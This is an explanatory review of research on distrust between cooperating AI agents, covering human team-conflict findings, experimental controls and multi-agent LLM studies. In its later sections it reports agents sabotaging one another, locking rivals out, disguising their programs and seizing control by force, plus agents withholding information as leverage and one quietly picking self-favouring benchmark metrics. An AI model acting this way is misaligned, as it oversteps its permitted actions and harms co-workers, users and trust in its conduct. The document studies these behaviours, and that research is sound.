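# Distrust between AI agents that work together: how it starts, what it does to communication, and when it makes the task fail

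## What distrust between AI agents means

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and messages to pursue an assigned goal over many steps. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent built on the same model might read forty files, change six of them, run the tests and write to a colleague about the result. Several agents that work in the same setting and affect one another's results form a multi-agent system. Researchers have begun to ask whether the agents in such a system can come to treat one another as unreliable or hostile, and whether their work then suffers.

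Teams of this kind are already in ordinary use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that processes new hires and has to coordinate with agents that open computer accounts and agents that set up payroll. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, the agents in a team share a task list, claim work from it and message each other directly, according to the company's documentation. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that share the daily upkeep of a codebase, each with its own task, while people set the goals and review the output.

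### What the members need from each other

For example, three agents might build a small web shop together. They share a code repository (a store of program files that records every change) and a message channel. Agent A writes the database, agent B writes the checkout page, and agent C runs the tests and reports what breaks.

B needs information that only A has. If A renames the field that holds the price, B's page stops working until B learns the new name. A and B both need honest reports from C, because "all tests pass" is useless if C never ran them. All three need to agree on some fairly arbitrary points, such as whether the shop stores prices in dollars or in cents. Either unit works as long as they all use the same one. Each agent also needs the others not to interfere with its work. For example, A must not overwrite B's files or shut down a test that C is running.

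Software can enforce some of the restraint. On Anthropic's engineering blog, an engineer describes a setup where each agent "locks" a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control program git forces the second to pick another. It is much harder to write a program that guarantees that C's report is true or that A remembers to mention the renamed field, so the agents have to rely on each other for those things.

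### Distrust and the things it resembles

Psychologists usually define trust by what goes on in a person's mind. Colquitt, Scott and LePine, in *Trust, trustworthiness, and trust propensity*, describe it as the intention to accept vulnerability to someone, based on positive expectations of their behaviour. They distinguish it from trustworthiness, which consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. Nobody can inspect an agent's intentions directly, so a definition based on behaviour is more useful here. An agent distrusts another when it acts as though the other's messages or actions are unreliable or ill-meant. For example, agent A distrusts agent C if A repeats every test that C has reported on, or plans its work as though C had never sent the report. Calling this distrust implies nothing about A's feelings. Reid and colleagues use words like "planning" and "reasoning" in the same way,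 to describe outputs that we would call planning or reasoning if a person had produced them, without implying anything about the mechanism that produced them.

An agent may act quite differently depending on whether it thinks another agent is unreliable or ill-meaning. If A doubts C's ability, A has a reason to check C's work. If A doubts C's benevolence or integrity, A also has a reason to hide things from C or lock C out of the files, and then C can't do its job.

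Hostility, withholding and task disagreement often occur alongside distrust, but an agent can show any of them without distrusting anyone. Hostility is insulting, cold or aggressive language from one agent to another. Withholding means not passing on information that another agent needs or has asked for. Task disagreement is a dispute about the work itself, as when one agent wants amounts in dollars, another wants them in cents, and each gives reasons.

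Suppose C reports that the checkout page crashes when the basket is empty. B thanks C warmly and leaves the bug alone, having put the report down in its working notes as probably wrong. This is distrust with perfect manners, and a search of the message log for rude words would miss it. (If B had simply lost track of the report among two hundred other messages, the log might look exactly the same, and there would be no distrust in it at all.)

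Or suppose A calls B's code garbage in every message, but announces each renamed field within a minute and accepts B's corrections when they are right. A is hostile but still gives B everything B needs, and on this evidence A doesn't distrust B.

Suppose that C has twice reported passing tests for code that doesn't start, so A begins to rerun C's tests before building on its code. By the definition above, A distrusts C, and A is right to. Distrust is justified caution when it is proportionate to the risk and the other agent's record or the content of its message gives good grounds for it. Without such caution, the team would build C's mistakes into its own work. So a count of distrustful acts can't show that something has gone wrong in a team unless we also know whether the other agent deserved the distrust.

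Withholding has a similar complication because its definition doesn't specify a motive. A may not tell B the new field name because it treats B as an opponent, or because it never worked out that B needed it. The second case is a capability limit, meaning a failure that would occur even if every agent were fully willing to cooperate.

### The claimed chain

The claim that distrust makes agent teams fail is a claim about a sequence of five links. In the web shop it might go like this:

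1. **Trigger.** B's latest change wipes out two hours of A's work.
2. **Attitude.** A starts to treat B as careless or malicious. This shows in A's working notes and in its choices.
3. **Changed communication.** A's messages turn curt, or A stops announcing its changes, or A disregards what B writes.
4. **Worse coordination.** B builds on a field that no longer exists, and the two agents repair the same file in incompatible ways.
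5. **Worse result.** The shop opens late, or charges customers a hundred times the right price.

The early part of this is plausible. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, quoted on the site skybrian-links, three Claude agents had contradictory orders for the same program. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other.

Still, any of these steps can happen without leading to the next. A may decide the lost work was an accident and carry on. A may fill its notes with suspicion and still answer every question in full. If A does go silent, B can still read the change in the repository. And a team may waste half its effort on duplicate repairs and still deliver a shop that passes every test. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026) found, for example,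 that agents instructed to be disagreeable argued far more, and results in research and bargaining mostly fell, but most models' coding results held up.

If each of the four steps from one link to the next happens 70% of the time, independently of the others, a trigger leads to a worse result by this route in about 24% of cases (0.7⁴). So even if provoked agents clearly turn hostile, that is fairly weak evidence that provoked teams fail.

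Coordination can also suffer without any distrust, as when A forgets to mention the renamed field. Failure can also cause distrust, since members of a team that is failing for lack of skill have plenty to blame each other for. A log with angry messages in the middle and a broken shop at the end is consistent with all of these explanations.

### Where the idea comes from

The expectation that distrust should damage a team comes from research on people. In the mid-1990s, the management researcher Karen Jehn distinguished relationship conflict, which is friction, anger and personality clashes, from task conflict, which is differences of opinion about the work and roughly matches task disagreement between agents. Textbooks adopted her argument that relationship conflict does harm, while task conflict can help on non-routine work because it makes people examine the problem more carefully.

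*Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, of how conflict relates to team performance. In most of those studies, team members reported how much friction or anger there was in their group and how often people disagreed about the work, and researchers compared the answers with the team's performance. Both kinds of conflict were correlated with worse performance, and to the same degree.

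Two larger meta-analyses have since revised the earlier findings. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012) covered 116 studies of 8,880 groups, and *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun) covered 268 samples of teams. The table gives the average correlations between conflict and team performance, corrected for measurement error. Zero means no linear relation, and −1 would mean that more conflict always goes with worse performance.

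| Meta-analysis | Task conflict | Relationship conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Dreu and Weingart | −.23 | −.22 |
| de Wit and colleagues | −.01 | −.16 |
| Yuan and colleagues | −.09 | −.28 |

Relationship conflict correlates negatively with team performance in every sample. For task conflict, the average correlation is close to zero in the two larger samples, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that the middle 80% of true correlations run from −.48 to .30, so in some settings teams that argue more about the work do better.

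Trust seems to partly determine how much task conflict hurts performance. De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation of −.10 between task conflict and performance in studies where task and relationship conflict were weakly related, and −.35 where they were strongly related. They connect this with earlier work by Simons and Peterson, who found that the two kinds of conflict are more closely related in teams with low trust than in teams with high trust. On that reading, people are more likely to take a disagreement about money as an attack when they don't trust each other.

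In *Trust and team performance*, de Jong, Dirks and Gillespie (2016) pooled 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found an average correlation of .30 between trust and performance. This is a moderate correlation, corresponding to about 9% of the variation in performance between teams. It held after they controlled for the team's past performance, which makes it less likely that the correlation arises only because success builds trust. The correlation was weakest where people could complete their tasks alone, according to ScienceForWork's *Trust*, a summary for practitioners. This is what we would expect if trust matters because it lets people rely on what others know and do.

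All of this evidence is correlational. De Dreu and Weingart point out that poor performance may cause the conflict, for instance when members of a failing team blame each other. To show that hostility lowers performance, researchers have to introduce it deliberately.

*The Impact of Rudeness on Medical Team Performance* (Riskin, Erez and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 24 teams from newborn intensive care units in four Israeli hospitals. Each team had one doctor and two nurses, and treated a mannequin that stood in for a premature baby with a rapidly worsening bowel disease. A supposed American expert spoke to each team before the exercise and again partway through. Some teams, chosen at random, heard him say that he was "not impressed with the quality of medicine in Israel" and that staff like those he had seen there "wouldn't last a week" in his department. The other teams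 heard neutral remarks. Three judges, who didn't know which remarks each team had heard, then scored recordings of the exercise from 1 to 5. The teams treated rudely averaged 2.6 for diagnosis, against 3.2 for the others, and 2.8 for procedures such as resuscitation, against 3.3.

The judges also rated how well people shared information and how readily they asked team-mates for help, and both ratings fell after the rudeness. In the statistical model, reduced information-sharing accounted for part of the drop in diagnostic performance, and reduced help-seeking accounted for part of the drop in how well teams carried out procedures. This is close to the last three links of the chain, in which communication changes, coordination gets worse, and the result suffers.

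However, the experiment is weaker support for the chain than it first appears. The rude person was an outsider, and nothing he said gave the doctor a reason to distrust the nurses. The same judges rated both communication and performance from the same recordings, so a bad general impression could have lowered both ratings. The main comparison treats 72 people as independent cases even though they were randomly assigned as 24 teams, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Rudeness alone explained roughly 12% of the variation in scores. The figures of 52% and 43% come from the model that also includes information-sharing and help-seeking, although Riskin and colleagues at one point attribute them to rudeness itself.

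Other experiments of this type have had mixed results. In simulated operations by Katz and colleagues, described in the review *Kindness Isn't Just about Being Nice*, 91% of trainee anaesthetists passed when the surgeon was polite, compared with 64% when the surgeon was rude to the nurses in front of them. In a trial by Johnson and colleagues (2020), included in the review *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, an actor treated nurses rudely just before a simulated resuscitation. Overall scores for resuscitation and teamwork did not differ significantly, but 66% of the teams in the rude condition broke protocol by giving two shocks, while no team in the other condition did. The trial had 58 nurses in teams of two to four, so that percentage comes from a small number of teams.

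### Why agents may differ

The usual explanations for these effects are about human minds. Relationship conflict makes people anxious and distracts them from the task, and rudeness interferes with working memory. An agent has no career to protect and doesn't tire at the end of a shift. Many agents start each session with no memory of the last one, so they can carry something like a grudge into the next session only if a record of it survives.

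Developers also train their models to be agreeable. When Keluskar and colleagues gave agents no personality instructions, disagreements made up 0 to 3% of the communicative acts they counted in coding teams. Agents like these may well trust each other too much. Reid and colleagues list six main ways a multi-agent system controlled by a single organisation can fail. The list includes conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them independently, but it does not include distrust. A little more distrust might improve the work of a team with conformity bias.

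Some of the human evidence should still apply to agents. B needs the name of the renamed field whether or not B can feel slighted, so anything that stops A from passing it on will hurt the team's work. Language models also learn from human writing, in which one insult tends to draw another, so an agent could reproduce the outward pattern of a quarrel without any of the causes that drive one in people. We need experiments on agents to find out whether they do this and whether it harms their work. Those experiments must account for the fact that a team of agents may fail a task even when every member is polite and willing.

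## How experiments separate unwillingness from lack of skill

When a team of agents fails, its members may have been unwilling to cooperate, unable to do the work, or both, and the message log often fits either explanation. For example, if agent B in the web shop never receives the new field name, agent A may have decided not to help, or it may have sent the name in a badly formed command that the system rejected.

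Experimenters usually create distrust by adding a line to an agent's instructions, such as "you don't trust your teammates", but this line may also make the agent worse at its own work. For example, the agent might put more effort into sounding suspicious than into the code. A team of such agents would do worse even if its members never communicated.

### Controls and what they rule out

To judge a team's score, we need to know the ceiling, which is the best score possible in that setting. Researchers usually find it by running a scripted team that never makes a mistake. If the scripted team scores 60 because time runs out, agents who also score 60 did as well as they could. The gap between a team's score and the ceiling shows how much failure there is to explain, but not what caused it.

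To test whether a model has the skill a task needs, researchers can have one agent do the whole task alone. This is called a single-agent arm, an arm being one of the versions of an experiment that researchers compare. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used two such arms with small mazes drawn in text. In one, the agent saw the whole map. In the other, it had to combine two copies of the map, each missing about half the squares. Then two copies of the same model got one incomplete map each and had to agree on every move. About a third of the 32 models did significantly worse with the two incomplete copies than with the whole map, so they had trouble combining information even when working alone. Nearly all 32 models did worse in pairs than alone. *CooperBench* (2026) found that in programming, too, agents that cooperate do much worse than one agent with the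 same total workload.

Agents can show this gap even when they are willing to cooperate, because they can misunderstand each other. Davidson and colleagues print an exchange in which two agents running xAI's Grok 3 both describe squares by pairs of numbers, but one puts the row first and the other puts the column first. Both seem to be trying to help. A single-agent arm therefore rules out lack of skill at the task, but not at communicating.

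The score of a single agent with all the facts isn't always a reliable upper limit on how well a team can do. *GPTNT* (2026) uses the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. Most models did better when a single agent could see the bomb and read the manual, but Google's Gemini did worse overall.

In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on each task alone, then with a scripted teammate who behaves well, then with one who causes a problem. They scored each model only on the tasks it could do alone. In one group of tasks, the model and a teammate had to agree on how to divide supplies to get the highest total value. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split in 100% of runs alone, 84% with a normal teammate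 and 14% with one who pushed, used guilt and threatened to leave. Ordinary teamwork therefore lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points, and the teammate's conduct lowered it by another 70. The deals made under pressure were still worth 95% of the best total on average, so the loss in value was much smaller than the 14% suggests. These models failed by giving in, which is nearly the opposite of distrust, but researchers could test distrust with the same three versions by using a teammate who gives the model grounds for suspicion.

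To find out which of two agents caused a failure, researchers can replace one with software that answers every question the other asks. If the remaining agent still can't finish the task, its partner's silence wasn't the only problem. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), two agents needed each other's intermediate results and had access to the same store for notes, but neither had been told that the other existed. Google's gemini-3.7-flash never wrote its result to the store in 100 trials, and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 did so in 9 of 50. When the partner's value was already in the store, all four models tested read it. The agents' failure was in not sharing their own results, and it makes little sense to call that unwillingness when they didn't know that another agent needed them.

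Other controls address the wording of an instruction. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) points out that "cold" and "harsh" carry a negative tone as well as describing a personality, so a researcher who uses them can't tell whether the tone or the personality caused the harm. Testing a version in neutral words separates the two. A flat-refusal control tests whether an agent with a disagreeable personality is just obeying an order to say no. The researcher orders other agents to refuse, without giving them a personality, and compares their behaviour with that of the disagreeable agents. Keluskar and colleagues used both controls. They found that loaded words explained only part of the harm, and that agents simply ordered never to accept an offer behaved differently from disagreeable ones.

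Researchers also need to check that the instruction changed the agents' attitude, because equal scores for distrustful and neutral teams could mean either that distrust is harmless or that the instruction had no effect. In Keluskar and colleagues' coding teams, the disagreeable personality raised disagreements from almost none to about half of all communicative acts in three models, but only to 10% in DeepSeek V3.1. Counting disagreements is a useful check, although disagreement is only indirect evidence of distrust. *Not Birds of a Feather* mentions an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave each agent a different personality and reported large gains in reasoning, but did not check that the agents displayed those personalities.

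Agents may also misunderstand the rules. The harmony game tests for this because each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. An agent that refuses to cooperate has probably misunderstood the game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2) cooperated every time, while older models without extended reasoning did not show the same understanding.

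### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers run teams and single agents on the same tasks, giving them either a neutral or a distrustful instruction. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Neutral | Distrustful | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Single agent | 90 | 85 | 5 |

The distrustful instruction lowers the teams' score from 70 to 50 and the single agents' score from 90 to 85. Single agents have no teammates to distrust, so their 5-point drop must come from damage to their own work. If the teams suffer the same damage, interaction between agents accounts for (70 − 50) − (90 − 85) = 15 points of their drop.

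That condition matters a lot. Suppose each team has three agents and succeeds only if all three do their part. If each agent keeps about 94% (85/90) of its usual success rate, the team keeps about 84% (0.944³) of its own. The team's score would then fall from 70 to 59 even without any trouble between the agents, and interaction would account for only 9 of the 20 points.

The estimate is also noisier than the scores it comes from. If each of the four averages has a standard error of 3 points, the 15-point estimate has a standard error of 6, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27. "Interaction" also covers every effect that occurs only when agents work together, including long messages that leave less time for work. To attribute the 15 points to distrust, researchers still need to find the information that agents withheld or disbelieved.

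### Ten agents that can share for free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents help each other when helping has no downside for the helper. The experiment works by automating one side of an exchange.

Ten agents, all running the same model, play for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as "Q4 sales data", and at the start each piece belongs to one agent. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. Once an agent holds all four, it can submit the task, earn $10,000 and get a new task. A public directory lists who has what, and on its turn an agent can make as many requests and send as many pieces as it likes. The sender keeps a copy of everything it sends. An agent can also send false values, which halve the earnings from the recipient's task but lose the sender nothing. The instructions tell all the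 agents to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate.

Agent *i* earns

Rᵢ = r × (xᵢ,₁ + xᵢ,₂ + … + xᵢ,₂₀)

where r is the $10,000 for a task and xᵢ,ₜ is the number of tasks that the agent submits in round t. (Yadav and colleagues define x as 0 or 1, but an agent can submit both of its tasks in one turn, so a count fits the game better.) The group earns

W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀

Rᵢ has no term for sending information, so an agent that cared only about Rᵢ would have no direct reason to share or to withhold. An agent that followed its instructions and maximised W would always share. Yadav and colleagues call this difference the instruction-utility gap. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a selfish player has a direct reason not to cooperate.

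To find the most tasks a team could complete, they scripted one that requests every missing piece from every holder, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can. Each task takes two rounds, one to request the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. The scripted team averaged 204, slightly more because copies spread during the game and agents then need to request fewer pieces.

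In the automated-request arm, software asks for every missing piece on each agent's behalf, and the agents decide whether to answer. In the automated-fulfilment arm, software truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. Yadav and colleagues interpret a low score with automated requests as a sign that agents won't share, and a low score with automated fulfilment as a sign that they can't ask or submit properly. The table gives average scores as percentages of the ceiling.

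| Model | Baseline | Automated requests | Automated fulfilment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |

OpenAI's o3 comes close to the maximum when software does the sharing, but stays near 15% when the agents have to share. Gemini-2.5-Flash agents, by contrast, share readily but are bad at asking and submitting. GPT-4.1-mini does badly in every condition.

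Eight models are too few to show whether more capable models cooperate less, as the paper's title suggests they may. The correlation between the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, a measure of general capability, and tasks completed was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.8. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared how eleven models did alone and with a partner. The weakest succeeded about half as often with a partner as alone, and the gap narrowed steadily as capability rose.

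### What the agents wrote, and what helped

The prompt requires every agent to write its strategy for the turn in a field called "private_thoughts". Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and under 3% for every other model. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had none. o3 and GPT-5-mini often used the language of trade, although the game has no market. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information deliberately.

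They also tried three interventions. The first spelled out the best policy: request what you need, send what others ask for, and submit as soon as you can. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' earnings, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier thoughts. The table shows the average number of tasks completed, out of a maximum of about 204.

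| Model | Baseline | Explicit policy | Sharing bonus | Limited visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |

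The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. This is fairly good evidence that o3's agents could have shared more without it, since money wouldn't help an agent that didn't know how to send a piece. But responses to the bonus don't identify the other supposedly unwilling models. GPT-5-mini gained more from the explicit policy, and for o3-mini the bonus was the least useful of the three interventions. The policy also includes an order to send what others ask for, so a gain from it could come from greater willingness, greater skill or both. The effect of limited visibility is even harder to interpret because it removes several things at once.

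### Were the agents really unwilling?

The case for unwillingness is weakest for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50.4% to 17.2% when software took over the requests, and GPT-5-mini's roughly halved, although the agents had one job fewer and should have scored at least as well. In the baseline, o3-mini's agents answered 94.6% of requests, and only 0.1% of their private thoughts contained the phrases about withholding or leverage. With automated requests, they still answered 76.5%. Because the software repeats requests every round, refusing the rest would hardly cut output this far unless the agents kept refusing the same ones.

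The flood of requests may itself have done harm. Messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3 for o3-mini. Part of this is arithmetic, because the agents completed fewer tasks, but total traffic also seems to have grown, from roughly 450 messages to 820. Meanwhile, o3-mini's agents submitted only 60.7% of the tasks for which they already had all four pieces, down from 95.4%. An agent that is holding out for a better deal has no reason to leave its own finished work unsubmitted. (Gemini-2.5-Pro dealt with about 630 messages in the same arm and reached 99% of the ceiling, so not every model has this problem.)

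The automated-request arm doesn't isolate sharing, because agents still have to notice what they have received and submit it. The submission rate for o3 was 42.6% in this arm, compared with 100% under automated fulfilment. Researchers could isolate sharing by automating submission as well, or by limiting the automated requests to the number that agents send by themselves. A high score under automated fulfilment shows that agents can ask and submit when they don't have to deal with anyone else's requests, which is easier than doing everything at once.

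The evidence of unwillingness is stronger for o3, but its agents may not have understood the rules. One of them wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." It would have retained the information anyway, because the sender always keeps a copy. The prompt in the paper's appendix tells agents to "transfer" information and never mentions that they keep it, although they could work this out from their list of holdings. An agent that thinks it is giving a piece away might reasonably want something in return. Yadav and colleagues could have tested this by asking the agents what happens to a piece after they send it.

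The private thoughts can't settle the matter. Yadav and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that such text may rationalise a choice rather than cause it. Asking for a "complete strategy" in the prompt also encourages strategic talk. At least some of the entries seem to come from runs other than the baseline, since o3-mini completed 27 tasks per run in the analysis of thoughts and 103 in the baseline.

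The absence of suspicious phrases is also weak evidence of goodwill. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), experimenters told models that they were in an evaluation. Claude Fable 5.1 mentioned this in only 29% of its responses, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never did. A model's visible reasoning can therefore leave out a relevant fact that the model was given.

Even if o3 was unwilling, its behaviour looks more like bargaining than suspicion. A distrustful agent would doubt the values it received, or withhold information because it expected others to misuse it. The phrase search had no category for either, and the phrases it found were mostly about leverage. On this evidence, o3's agents were withholding information, but we can't say that they distrusted each other.

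Bargaining can also be useful here, even though sharing has no direct effect on Rᵢ. If the other nine agents trade piece for piece, an agent that gives everything away early may have nothing left to offer. All ten agents run the same model, so a slight tendency to bargain could reinforce itself. In the mazes of Davidson and colleagues, where two agents share one result and have no private earnings, o3 opened by proposing a coordinate system and asking for the missing squares, and it did much better with a copy of itself than GPT-4.1-mini did. Whatever made o3 withhold information in the trading game is therefore not present in every shared task.

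Yadav and colleagues also varied the length of the game and the number of agents. The ranking of the models mostly held with 10 or 30 rounds. With 20 agents, o3-mini completed 187 tasks, or 46.8% of the 400 that a perfect team should manage, barely down from 51.4% with ten agents. DeepSeek-R1 fell much further on this measure, from 42.2% to 20.4%. The paper reports that the share of completable tasks that agents submitted collapsed with 20 agents, for instance from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. But that 46.8% seems to be the share of a perfect team's total, so the two figures are probably not comparable.

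### Newer models

All eight models date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication on newer ones. The current flagship models that Wu and colleagues tested drew out a fact that a teammate hadn't thought to mention in 88% of tests, compared with 30% for models whose weights are public. But these tests don't measure whether a model gives information to its teammates, which is what o3 had trouble with.

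*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes closer, although its agents have to give something up to help. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. The helper pays a fee to find out and gives up the reward for a question of its own. It can then post a warning.

In one version, Malenfant scripted the partner so that help always led to success, and varied the fee and the helper's share of the team's reward. With two agents, the helper gains from helping only if its share is greater than 0.35 + k, where 0.35 is the reward it gives up and k is the fee. Malenfant also checked that the models could tell which choice would earn them more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 were right every time, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain their decisions about helping. Sol never helped when its share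 was just below the threshold and always helped when it was just above. When helping left the helper worse off, Opus 4.8 still helped in 46.3% of decisions and Fable 5 in 97.9%.

Fable 5 behaved quite differently without a script. Its agents helped 55.6% of the time when the fee was zero but only 5.6% of the time when it was 0.15, even though at that fee two agents would still have done better if both had helped than if neither had. Their teams never succeeded at any fee. One possible reason is that a live partner, unlike the scripted one, may fail to do its part, which makes helping less worthwhile. A researcher who had seen only the scripted version would have concluded that Fable 5 was almost unconditionally helpful.

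A team can also succeed without cooperating. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompts of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and team success rose from 22.2% to 100% while the rate of helping fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents had learned that the most attractive option in the game was always the unsafe one, so they no longer needed warnings. When Malenfant made an option's safety unrelated to how attractive it looked, success dropped to 12.5%.

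## What makes agents start to distrust one another

Researchers have studied three things that might make one agent start to distrust another: interference that nobody explains, a warning that some agents may be malicious, and a label that puts the other agent in a different group. An agent that suffers interference at least learns something about how another agent behaves. From a general warning or an arbitrary label it learns nothing about any particular agent, so the resulting distrust is harder to justify. (An agent may also distrust a partner because it remembers being cheated, but memory matters more for how long distrust lasts.)

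### Unexplained interference

The sabotage among three Claude agents mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of the same model each had their own computer, and all three could change a backend, the part of a web service that runs on a server, which was a Python program on a fourth computer. Anthropic told each agent to rewrite the backend in a different programming language, such as Rust, TypeScript or Go. At the start, none of them knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. The set-up imitates something the company had seen in real use.

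Suppose an agent deploys a program in Rust and soon finds a TypeScript version in its place. It restores the Rust version, and the TypeScript one comes back. The cause could be an automatic program that restores old files, a colleague with different orders, or an intruder. All the models Anthropic tested quickly assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. Agents protected their own work, shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared computer, and disguised their programs as something harmless or as a rival's. The sabotage grew more aggressive over time.

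Their assumption was partly right. The other agents were replacing the work deliberately, because their orders required it. They were wrong about the motive, since each of the others was also just trying to finish a legitimate job. But the assumption soon became more accurate. Once one agent has locked another out, the victim is right to be cautious, although escalating sabotage is out of proportion. Anthropic's account doesn't include how often agents accused each other before any of them had done deliberate harm. That figure would show how much of the distrust began as a misreading.

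### How the conflicts ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended. Some ended by force, when one agent locked the others out, and some by passivity, when all but one gave up. Others ended in a truce, when every agent agreed to a resolution, such as all standing down, and the rest never settled.

With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or didn't settle. Dozens of their episodes were still unresolved after four hours, while agents running Opus 4.8 or a Mythos model mostly settled within two.

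To reach a truce, the agents had to recognise that the others had conflicting orders and weren't simply hostile. They often explained themselves in text files or in commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. In many of the successful episodes, they apologised, removed their sabotage, described the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly. This suggests that agents give up the hostile interpretation fairly easily once they have a better explanation.

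In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to find out which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent, which expected Rust to win, looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and handed over the codebase. The dispute ended peacefully, but those two agents gave up what their users had asked for, under rules that a competitor had designed to its own advantage. They might have served their users better by being a bit more suspicious.

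A more capable agent can negotiate better, but it can also seize control faster. The Mythos models often locked out their rivals before resolving anything constructively. In some of these episodes, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, so the 98% for Mythos 5 can include episodes with a successful takeover. Anthropic suspects that a peaceful ending depends on whether a model considers how the others will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do, and on whether it is willing to stop and consult a human. A model that is excellent at programming can still lack both traits.

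Agents may sometimes have used force without distrusting one another. One Mythos Preview agent, while considering whether to revoke the others' access, called doing so "potentially harmful to real colleagues" and weighed that harm against an endless cycle of replacements that would leave the service unusable. An agent can apparently consider locking others out even when it sees them as well-meaning, so the number of episodes that ended by force is a poor measure of distrust.

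The agents in this experiment had conflicting goals. They couldn't deliver one backend in three languages, so at most one of them could carry out its order, however much they trusted each other. Members of an ordinary team, like the agents building the web shop, usually want the same product. Anthropic didn't test a version in which it told the agents about each other at the start, or one in which their orders were compatible. We therefore can't say how much of the sabotage came from the interference itself, how much from the incompatible orders, and how much from the agents not knowing about each other.

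An experiment with four versions could separate these causes. The agents would have either compatible or incompatible orders, and they would either know about each other from the start or not. If agents with compatible orders also assumed malice when another agent accidentally overwrote their files, interference alone would be enough to start distrust. If one sentence about the other agents and their orders prevented most of the sabotage, the main problem would be missing information, which would be easy to fix. Mixing models would also be useful, because every agent in Anthropic's episodes faced copies of itself.

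### A warning

An agent might also distrust teammates that have done nothing wrong, because its instructions mention that some agents could be malicious. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) studied this in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, using a game in which a group has to agree on a number.

Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, it proposes a number and gives a short public explanation. It then sees all the proposals and votes to stop or continue. The game stops when at least two thirds vote to stop, and it ends in failure if that hasn't happened after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the honest agents finish with the same number and one of them started with it. Berdoz and colleagues call this valid consensus. No agent benefits from one number winning over another, so there is no conflict of interest like the one over the backend.

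When all the agents are honest, a simple program could win 100% of the time. Each agent would propose its own number in the first round, switch to the lowest proposal in the second, and vote to stop.

Berdoz and colleagues played the game with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents, all honest. They warned some groups that there might be Byzantine agents among them, a distributed computing term for members that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Groups running Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 59.1% of games with the warning and 75.4% without it. Groups without the warning also reached consensus in half the time. Groups that failed usually ran out of rounds and rarely settled on an invalid number.

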